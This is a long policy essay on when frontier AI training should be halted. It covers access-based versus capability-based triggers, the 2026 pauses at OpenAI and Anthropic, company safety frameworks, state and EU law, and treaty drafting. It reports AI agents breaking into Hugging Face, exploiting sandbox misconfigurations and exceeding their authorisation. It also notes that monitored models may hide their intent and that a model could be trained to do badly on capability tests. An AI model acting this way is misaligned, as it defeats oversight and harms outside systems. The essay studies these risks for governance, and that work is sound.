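|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 600 |
| Gate | 200 | 150 | 100 | 15 | 60 | 525 |
| Isolation | 100 | 150 | 90 | 150 | 10 | 500 |
| Isolation and gate | 100 | 150 | 90 | 15 | 70 | 425 |
| Halt | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 150 | 310 |

The halt is better here, more because of what the run is teaching the model than because the sandbox leaks. Even if isolation removed 90% of T, as in the first example, isolation with a gate would total 345, and the halt would still be better. If the sandbox leaked but the run taught nothing alarming, so that a halt reduced the other losses by only a fifth, the halt would total 470 and isolation with a gate would be better. With other numbers, a bad enough sandbox could justify a halt by itself. But the run's effect on the weights matters a great deal, because the same weights will be used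 in every later setting.

The tables don't cover what happens after six months. In the second example, the halt avoids $440 million of expected loss. If the company then restarts the same run with the same sandbox and environments, it has mostly postponed that loss. A temporary halt is worth little unless somebody uses the time to change something, so the condition for resuming matters more than the length of the halt.

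The tables also count every dollar of loss equally, no matter who bears it. Suppose the company in the second example would bear only 30% of the harm, and other people the rest, but would pay the full cost of any measure. A halt would then cost the company $198 million in total and isolation alone would cost it $157 million, so it would choose isolation, even though a halt would be better when everyone's losses are counted. This is an argument for letting someone other than the developer decide, at least when the possible harm is large. Real estimates of these losses would also be very uncertain, and a developer who wanted to continue training could probably find numbers to support doing so.

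### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI halted work in several ways after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It first paused inference with frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. RL requires inference, so the pause also halted training in the RL runs it covered. Because the criterion was access, a frontier run with no code execution and no tools could presumably have continued.

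OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed more changes first. This is close to the approach proposed in the remedy objection, except that OpenAI stopped the work before it fixed the access. It probably had to, because in the first days it didn't know which sandboxes it could trust.

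The two-week pause came later and covered RL on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used it to harden its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring to more runs. So this pause was also mostly about access. OpenAI redesigned its networks so that a single compromised workload or service would not by itself give a model unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks.

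Capability became a factor on August 7, when OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A sandbox that is acceptable for a weaker model might therefore be unacceptable for Astra. This works like a composite trigger in which greater measured capability requires stronger isolation, and work stops only where the isolation falls short. Eleven days later, some Astra training met the standard, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, which is a sensible response to the concern that a halt would keep developers from fixing the model.

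OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for a different reason. In the meantime, it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards, and gather more evidence of alignment. A perfect sandbox would have achieved only part of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the company's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He attributed the slowdown to accumulated research findings rather than one decisive event.

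| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | What had to change before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier inference in research clusters, where runs could execute code or might reach the internet | Access | A safer way to execute code, then a decision on each workload |
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Access and gaps in monitoring | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
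| Astra and cyber workloads below the new standard | Access, judged more strictly because of capability | A move to environments that met the standard |
| The largest planned RL run | Too little evidence of alignment | Results from smaller runs, and tested safeguards |

Some of the conditions are easier for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can find out whether a workload has moved to a new environment, but nobody outside OpenAI could say when the company had met the condition of "more evidence of alignment", because it has no published threshold.

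It is unclear whether the largest run has resumed. In August, OpenAI's executives did not estimate how long the new procedures would delay it. The company's October account of its training environments covers resuming frontier training with stronger defences, so at least some frontier training was restarting by then, but this run may not have been included. In September, OpenAI had described full safety cases for training runs, like those used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal it was still working towards. If the run did restart that autumn, it probably did so with less than a full safety case.

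### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. The overhead applies only to inference, so if inference accounts for 70% of RL compute, the share the ROME team cites for rollouts, monitoring would add about 14% to the whole run. On a fixed set of computers, a 100-day run would then take about 114 days, so permanent monitoring would add about as much time as the two-week pause did.

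That is a substantial cost, but unlike a pause, it provides monitoring that remains in place when training resumes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

Part of the monitoring reads the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found in earlier research that this technique doesn't catch all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent. The new system also examines the model's internal activity and its actions, which should help. Still, if a run were teaching a model to conceal things, the monitoring would become less reliable as the model became more dangerous. A developer who saw signs of this would have a good reason to stop the run even if the monitoring had raised no alarms.

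### Anthropic's paused environments

In mid-August, Anthropic publicly took the opposite position to OpenAI, saying it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. On August 31 it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July.

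The dates suggest that some environments were paused when Anthropic made the earlier statement. The pause and the statement may be consistent, because the pause covered environments where the safeguards were not yet good enough, and the statement was about what would follow if the safeguards were good enough. But outsiders who heard in August that no pause was necessary might reasonably have assumed that none was under way.

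Anthropic paused some training mainly because of the access its models had. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, quote the company's explanation that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. The July incidents had shown that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It then reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling. It did find that models had exploited several kinds of configuration mistake, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

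By the end of August, most of Anthropic's RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments had to wait for human review, and others for an update to the detector of escape attempts. Halting individual environments, as Anthropic did, interrupts less training than stopping a whole run, and it suits RL because a model's access varies between environments. It would work less well against a habit the model had already learned, because the model would carry it into the environments that stayed open.

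Both companies' summer pauses mostly fit the remedy objection. The companies stopped training largely to gain time to fix the access, and they restarted each piece of work once they had fixed it. Disconnection and monitoring were the lasting remedies, but they take longer to install than the objection assumes. Closing one known connection is quick, but OpenAI took weeks to rebuild the isolation of a whole research cluster, and somebody had to decide what the models would do in the meantime.

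### Delaying a run that is mostly offline

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is harder to explain in terms of access. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the comparison above, T is close to zero during pretraining, so a trigger that required access would never have stopped this run.

Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of the company's weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Both reasons concern later stages, since I, W and R stay at zero for that model as long as the run has not started.

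The argument from security is weaker than it looks. If the yearly chance of losing a set of weights is 10%, as in one of the previous section's examples, the chance of losing them in six weeks is about 1.2%. Those weights would also be of little use to a thief, because the model would be barely into pretraining. If Anthropic's better security was going to be ready in January either way, starting in November would have exposed only these early checkpoints, not the valuable later ones.

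The delay makes more sense if Anthropic couldn't have done the security work and the training at once. Some evidence for this comes from *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), which reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. People who would have run the new model's training would then be working on its safety. It may also be easier to change how a run handles data and weights before it starts than halfway through.

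A company that has spent a large sum on a half-finished model will also be under commercial pressure to complete it, so the start of pretraining is probably the easiest time to insist on a higher standard. That would be a reason for a rule to set a condition at that point, but the condition should be about security and evidence of alignment, and including access would add nothing.

### How much time the delay buys

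The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because research continues during the delay, so the new run may start later but from a better position. The model relies on many uncertain assumptions, but it seems right that the postponement would be much shorter than the delay, since a training run is only one input to progress.

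Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because of the competition. He said US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks could be a third or more of a company's lead. A delay may set back the company that accepts it and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives, particularly if its competitors don't slow down.

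The estimate also measures how much the policy slows AI, which Anthropic didn't say was its aim. If the aim was to guard the weights better and train a better-behaved model, the right test is whether security and alignment improve by January. A delay of two or three days would be a poor result for a policy meant to slow AI, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the next model will be harder to steal.

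### The charge that the pauses are ad hoc

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer pauses as a first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. His criticism fits the facts, since each company decided for itself when to stop, what to stop, and when it had done enough to restart, and Anthropic disclosed its pause only after most of the work had resumed.

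Others doubt that a company will stick to such decisions when they become expensive. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered OpenAI's effort legitimate but told Axios that its length and robustness would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Anthropic's delay met little market pressure at first. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

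It is also unclear whether the November delay is real. In the comments on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the computers for their later training, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham pause. No public evidence settles this. Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators with employee-like access, who could check whether the pause is real, and this seems a better safeguard than hoping for a whistleblower.

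In reply to these criticisms, the companies agree that voluntary pauses are not enough. Both endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development. Anthropic wants that mechanism to be lawful, verifiable and effective. Legality matters because competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may run into legal trouble, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. Until such a mechanism exists, each company can only make its own decisions, which will look ad hoc to outsiders.

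Amodei also rejects stopping as the goal. In September he wrote that pacing means giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models and letting outside evaluators confirm that they have, rather than halting training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers have models worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei maintains that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

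Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly defended OpenAI's pause, arguing that a company should take enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety rather than delay for a fixed period. This agrees with the comparison above, in which the condition for resuming matters more than the number of weeks. It also makes the vagueness of the companies' conditions a bigger problem, because the standard determines how much time is enough.

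Some critics think the companies' approach doesn't go far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful operation can make the later risks acceptably small. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement, because he expects that many years of slowdown will be necessary. If they are right, better isolation and six-week delays won't be enough, whatever condition the companies attach to them.

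Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. That is better than a fixed date because it ties the restart to results. But the only stated test is the company's own satisfaction, and Anthropic has a reason to restart, since a longer delay would leave its own computers idle.

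## How company frameworks and laws divide conditions between training and release

Developers already state when they would hold back a model, in documents usually called safety frameworks. METR treats conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development as separate elements of these documents. Both apply when a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards for it are ready, but they address different missing safeguards. If a company can't yet stop customers from misusing a model, it can delay release and continue training. Delaying release does little good if the company can't stop thieves from copying the weights, because further training makes the weights more worth stealing. Poor weight security is therefore a more natural reason to halt development than a model's access to a live browser, and the frameworks mostly reflect that.

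### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI introduced its current thresholds in April 2025. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

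Internal use does not fit clearly under either training or release. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, the High thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement all trigger security controls. Biology and cybersecurity also require protection against misuse before external deployment, and cybersecurity probably requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. Self-improvement requires only security controls. This is odd because the High threshold there describes a model as useful as a strong engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher. Such a model would do most of its work inside the company, and stronger security for its weights wouldn't limit what it did there.

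The same commentary observed that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. Under the framework's default, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Capability alone triggers this training halt. The default became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI paused the Astra workloads that fell short of its new requirements. The pause seems consistent with the framework's text, but OpenAI had defined those requirements only in the preceding weeks, at about the time it had to meet them.

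The definition of Critical includes access and autonomy only as assumptions of the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* specifies that the model has the right tools and access and works "without a person guiding each step". The rating therefore describes what the model could do under those conditions, regardless of its actual access or autonomy, and would be the same for a copy of Astra on an unplugged drive.

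The access a model actually has matters later, when OpenAI chooses safeguards. From August 7, for example, OpenAI required its new monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, including outside training and tests, but not for use without tools. This rule combines capability with access, but it leads to monitoring rather than a halt. OpenAI also has an automatic stop that access alone can trigger, which 日本時事新聞 reported in November, for work in which a model reaches the internet. That stop responds to a breach of the rules and ends only the work in question, not the model's whole training.

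Autonomy gets less attention. The Decoder noted that the framework lists autonomous replication (a model copying and sustaining itself without help) and the bypassing of safety mechanisms as "research categories". OpenAI considers these risks too poorly understood for established safeguards, so they have no High or Critical threshold. The July break-in looked much like a failure of this kind, yet the threshold Astra reached in the following weeks was for cybersecurity. A model that often ignored limits but had only modest hacking skills might not reach any threshold.

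In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment and to better reflect the environments in which models operate. Such a revision could make access part of the framework's structure. As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published one. So far the promise has led to accounts of current practice, including the September document on Astra and OpenAI's November description of its safeguards at each stage. These are useful, but a company can more easily abandon a practice it has described than a commitment about when it will stop.

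### How much the framework binds OpenAI

In September 2025, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues criticised that year's text in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. Their method, which they call an affordance analysis, examines the affordances of the document rather than those of a model. They classified what the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows OpenAI to do, then compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks.

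They found that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks. It encourages OpenAI to deploy systems just below the High threshold, even though these systems might still contribute to severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The complaint about coverage is the weakest of these, because OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms and never intended it to cover everything in such a catalogue. The complaint about discretion is much stronger, because leadership makes the final decision on safeguards and a competitor's actions could weaken the limits on release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

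OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about its honesty and its habit of exceeding its authorisation, although the company's framework sets no threshold for either. No rule clearly required OpenAI to stop, and it had the discretion to carry on. The framework is therefore only modest evidence of whether OpenAI will halt its next worrying training run.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic made a firmer promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability to required protections. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

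A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the next capability threshold, or if Anthropic had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need more. Because the rule covered storage, Anthropic could break it by keeping a model's weights without the required protection, even if nobody was running the model.

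In February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), apparently the latest edition, took effect on July 8. It relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and a separate chapter sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. In the February version, Anthropic committed to delaying development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

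A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the change also means that two identical training runs could be treated differently depending on what a rival released last month. The policy gives access no fixed role in the decision. The company instead addresses it in the risk reports, where it argues that its safeguards, including sandboxes and monitoring, keep the risk acceptable. The pauses of 2026 therefore look more like choices the policy allowed than requirements.

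Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April as version 3.1, uses capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm if the company added no further mitigations. Much like OpenAI's test, this definition assumes an unrestricted setting. Since its 2025 version, the framework has required a reviewed safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before external launches at those levels. It also requires one before large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

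The April revision combined misalignment and AI research into one risk area, which makes sense if the main worry is a misaligned model doing AI research. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, called it an improvement but objected that it still relied on the company's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

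| Framework | Condition on release | Condition on internal use | Condition on further training | Place of access and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards at High | Probably safeguards at High in cybersecurity, for large-scale use | Safeguards at Critical, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Assumed in the capability test, then limited by safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A published risk assessment | Risk reports also cover internal models | A possible delay, depending on risk and on competitors | Part of the argument in a risk report |
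| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A reviewed safety case at critical levels | The same, for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | Security to match the capability level, with no fixed halt | Assumed in the capability levels, then limited by mitigations |

None of the three companies has made a model's actual access part of its trigger for halting training. They have some reason not to, since a company chooses its models' access and can change it the same day. If a threshold depended on access, whether a model met it could change whenever an engineer edited a setting. Capability changes more slowly and is harder to hide from a company's own evaluators. The drawback is that the thresholds don't cover weaker models such as ROME, whatever those models can reach.

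### What the laws reach

GovAI says frameworks like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The laws have largely kept the companies' division between training and release, and they require little of companies during training.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers once they start training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties come later or concern paperwork. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its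 assessments of internal risk. A public transparency report is due only at release.

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomy. It covers a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it. This defines a harm that companies must assess, but it doesn't limit unsupervised operation.

Under SB 53, California can't order a developer to stop a training run. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework, so if OpenAI's framework commits it to halt development in some circumstance and it doesn't, the state could seek a penalty. This answers part of the criticism from Coggins and colleagues, who wrote before the law took effect. It may also discourage firm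 commitments, since a company can't be penalized for breaking a promise to halt that it never made. A developer can still rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The reporting duty can cover incidents during training, but it applies only after they happen.

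Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same date and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own conditions on training, but the remedy would still be penalties and publicity, perhaps months after the run had ended.

The EU comes closest to the composite trigger. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, which can be well before training ends. It must then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including those from development. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists three types of risk sources: a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances together with other features of its setting. The last group includes access to tools, the level of human oversight,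 and vulnerability to exfiltration. Signatories agree to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable.

In principle, a signatory to the European code should already stop a training run if capability, propensity and access together make the risk unacceptable. But the developer judges whether the risk is unacceptable, and the code provides no scores or formula for deciding. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its recitals exempt some purely internal uses. A company could argue that the law doesn't cover a research model it never intended to release, like those in OpenAI's spring training runs.

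Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Most of these powers concern a model's availability on the market. The power to require risk reduction might extend to training if read broadly, but neither the Act nor the American state laws expressly allow regulators to halt a training run.

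### Amodei's proposal to block training

Anthropic's position changed during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government power to prevent or discourage companies from deploying models that could well cause a catastrophe. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would have covered models by capability, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. In November, Amodei extended the proposed government power to training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, internal deployments and frontier training that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national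 security.

Amodei's separate principle on pacing goes further. ABC News quotes him as favoring "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. In September he had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Amodei now prefers thresholds run by a qualified agency because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap on computing power only slows it down. Parekh thinks the two principles together come close to requiring a license to train, since an agency could stop a run without showing that harm was imminent.

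The proposal has no access threshold. Compared with a composite trigger that requires all its conditions, it would work like this:

composite trigger: halt if capability, propensity and access are all too high

Amodei's proposal: halt if capability is too high and safeguards are too weak for it

Access would matter mainly when judging the safeguards. A developer whose model crossed the threshold could cite its sandboxes, credential limits and rules on unsupervised work as reasons to continue. The two rules could lead to the same decision when it is clear what a model can reach, but they differ when it isn't. If an agency couldn't establish whether a sandbox leaked, it would have to let the run continue under the composite trigger. Under Amodei's version, it could block the run because the developer would not have shown that its safeguards were good enough.

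The second default seems better for very capable models. Anthropic believed its outside partner's tests had no internet connection, but they did, and OpenAI kept finding ways out of environments it had spent months hardening. However, the agency would sometimes stop safe runs, and it would need enough expertise to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. The rule could also block offline pretraining, where a model has practically no access, if the company's weight security were too poor for the model it was about to create.

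An agency could also consider access earlier, in the risk assessment that Amodei wants at the start of each frontier training run. The assessment would have to forecast the model's capabilities, but the developer would already have planned much of its access during the run. The developer could list which environments will have live connections, which credentials the model will hold, and how long it may act before a person reviews its actions. The agency could set conditions on the listed access before training began, and require a new assessment if the developer expanded it.

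Amodei wants blocking decisions to go through a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgments. That is sensible for a power this large, but the process would probably take weeks, and a model's behavior in RL can get worse in days. The agency would therefore be better suited to deciding whether a run may start or restart than to interrupting one that is going wrong. To interrupt a run, it would still depend on the developer's staff and alarms, or on evaluators embedded in the company.

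Congress may not pass such a law soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate. Amodei also intends his principles for state and foreign laws, and he wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, which Mowshowitz strongly agrees with. A state could therefore try a training condition first, although a company might train its models elsewhere in response.

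Parekh reports that on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved that their safeguards worked. Altman and Brockman didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Their proposal also bases its limits on capability and leaves the safeguards to deal with access, but without an agency, each developer would decide for itself whether its sandbox was good enough.

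## Writing an access condition into an international halt

An international halt has to work between governments that don't trust each other. A national regulator can demand a company's records and fine it for lying, but under a treaty the United States and China would each have to satisfy themselves that laboratories in the other country were complying. The wording of an access condition therefore determines both which training runs must stop and whether a suspicious foreign inspector could tell that the condition had been met.

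Suppose a treaty scores every large training run from 0 to 100 on capability and on access, with autonomy counted as part of access. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that every model has already failed a test of propensity. The drafters could then use the access score in three ways:

- Under an access-required draft, a run halts if it scores at least 70 on capability and at least 50 on access.
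- Under a sliding-scale draft, access lowers the capability level at which a halt begins. That level is 75 minus half the access score.
- Under a standing-conditions draft, a run halts if it scores at least 70 on capability, whatever its access. Every large run that continues must follow fixed rules, such as no live internet, no employees' credentials, and no more than four hours of activity without human review. A developer that breaks these rules has to stop the affected work, but can resume once it has fixed the problem.

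The table applies the drafts to three imagined runs. Kwon and Casper report that companies give internal systems the permissions in the second row, and the third run resembles ROME.

| Run | Capability | Access | Access required | Sliding scale | Standing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and isolated: RL on a disconnected cluster | 80 | 10 | Continues | Halts (level is 70) | Halts |
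| Capable and connected: an agent that can edit experimental code and start training runs | 80 | 70 | Halts | Halts (level is 40) | Halts |
| Less capable and connected: a coding agent with live internet | 50 | 70 | Continues | Halts (level is 40) | Continues after disconnection |

Every draft would halt the capable, connected run, so the choice of draft matters only for the other two. The access-required draft is the most permissive. Only the sliding scale would halt the weaker agent, but the agent's developer could avoid the halt by disconnecting it. That would cut its access score to 10 and raise the halting level to 70, well above the agent's capability of 50. The developer of the capable, isolated run could not avoid a halt this way, because even an access score of zero would raise the halting level only to 75.

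This ceiling is an advantage of the sliding scale, since isolation may not contain a very capable model. But the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the formula started from 90 instead of 75, the capable, isolated run would continue. Governments would have to agree on how to weigh access against capability, and there is no accepted method for doing that.

### Escaping a halt by disconnecting

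Suppose inspectors halt the capable, connected run on Monday under the access-required draft. On Tuesday the developer closes the internet connection and revokes the agent's credentials. The access score falls to 10, the condition no longer holds, and the run resumes. This may be a good result if the isolation is sound and lasts, because the danger during training is gone. But the developer can restore the connection once the inspectors leave.

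Even without cheating, the developer could finish the run in isolation and connect the model afterwards, when a rule about training no longer applies. The weights would be as capable, or nearly as capable, as if the run had been connected throughout. An access-required halt therefore does little to prevent the creation of dangerous weights, which is the main reason many people want an international halt.

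Random inspections would probably miss a short reconnection. Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced on an average of one day in 30 and always recognise a live connection. If a developer reconnects a model for three days, they have about a 10% chance of catching it. OpenAI's agents spent roughly three days breaking into Hugging Face. If the developer does this ten times, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 64%, but by then the model has had 30 days of access in total.

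Better drafting could close some of these gaps. A treaty could presume that every run is connected unless inspectors have recently confirmed its isolation, so declaring a run isolated would not be enough. It could also apply the limits on access to the weights and to any copies and derived models until an international body lifts them.

A third fix would be to require notice before access increases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes a rule like this for hardware. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would require governments to give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and to get a technical body's approval. A notice rule would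 be harder to enforce for access, because reconnecting a model without permission takes only a password, while moving a thousand chips takes trucks, power and a building.

### What a halt loses by ignoring access

If the trigger does not include access, a developer that spends heavily on isolation is treated the same as one that leaves its model online. Both capable runs in the table halt, although the connected one is much more likely to harm somebody that week. A developer that expects to be halted either way would pay for a better sandbox only to protect itself from its own model.

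Standing conditions solve part of this problem by making isolation compulsory. But they still don't reward developers for exceeding the minimum, and a single minimum may suit few runs. A ban on live internet access would make it harder to train a weak model to use websites, while a sandbox that meets the minimum may not contain a model that is good at escaping. The drafters could require stricter isolation for more capable models, as OpenAI did with Astra, but then the conditions would need capability scores too.

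Exceptions could supply the missing incentive. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body authorise some activities above the usual limits, such as safety evaluations and medical technology. The body could reserve some of these exceptions for developers with proven isolation. A developer could then continue training a capable model in a sealed environment for a stated purpose, but it would have to apply first and couldn't end a halt just by disconnecting the model.

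### The case for a trigger based on compute or capability

Scher and colleagues leave access out of their trigger. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, which would cover large RL runs.

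The treaty limits compute as a proxy for capability because inspectors can estimate compute in advance, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The treaty's technical body can also pause a run already under way if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which covers capability and something close to propensity. An attempt to break out of a sandbox would presumably count as worrisome behavior, but a live connection that the model had used properly might not.

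The strongest reason to ignore access is that the treaty is meant to keep certain models from existing. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more intrusive than controlling training alone. On that view, an isolated training run is only slightly better than a connected one.

Between rivals, a compute limit has the further advantage that a count of operations is harder to dispute in bad faith than the quality of a sandbox. Whether a sandbox is good enough is a matter of judgment, so an American inspector could fault a Chinese sandbox mainly to stop a competitor's run, or vice versa. A capability test falls in between, since developers can dispute the test or train a model to do badly on it.

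Lower monitoring costs may also make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. If the supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that secretly resumes training can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but an access condition that needed permanent inspectors in every laboratory would raise the cost of monitoring and so could shorten the agreement.

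However, compute is a crude proxy that gets worse over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match a run 27 times as large today. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, an unusual and burdensome step. *The Closing Window* (2026), which starts from the same treaty, adds that even small clusters would need monitoring if they could run catastrophically dangerous models. So a regime that begins by counting operations may eventually have to monitor how people use finished models.

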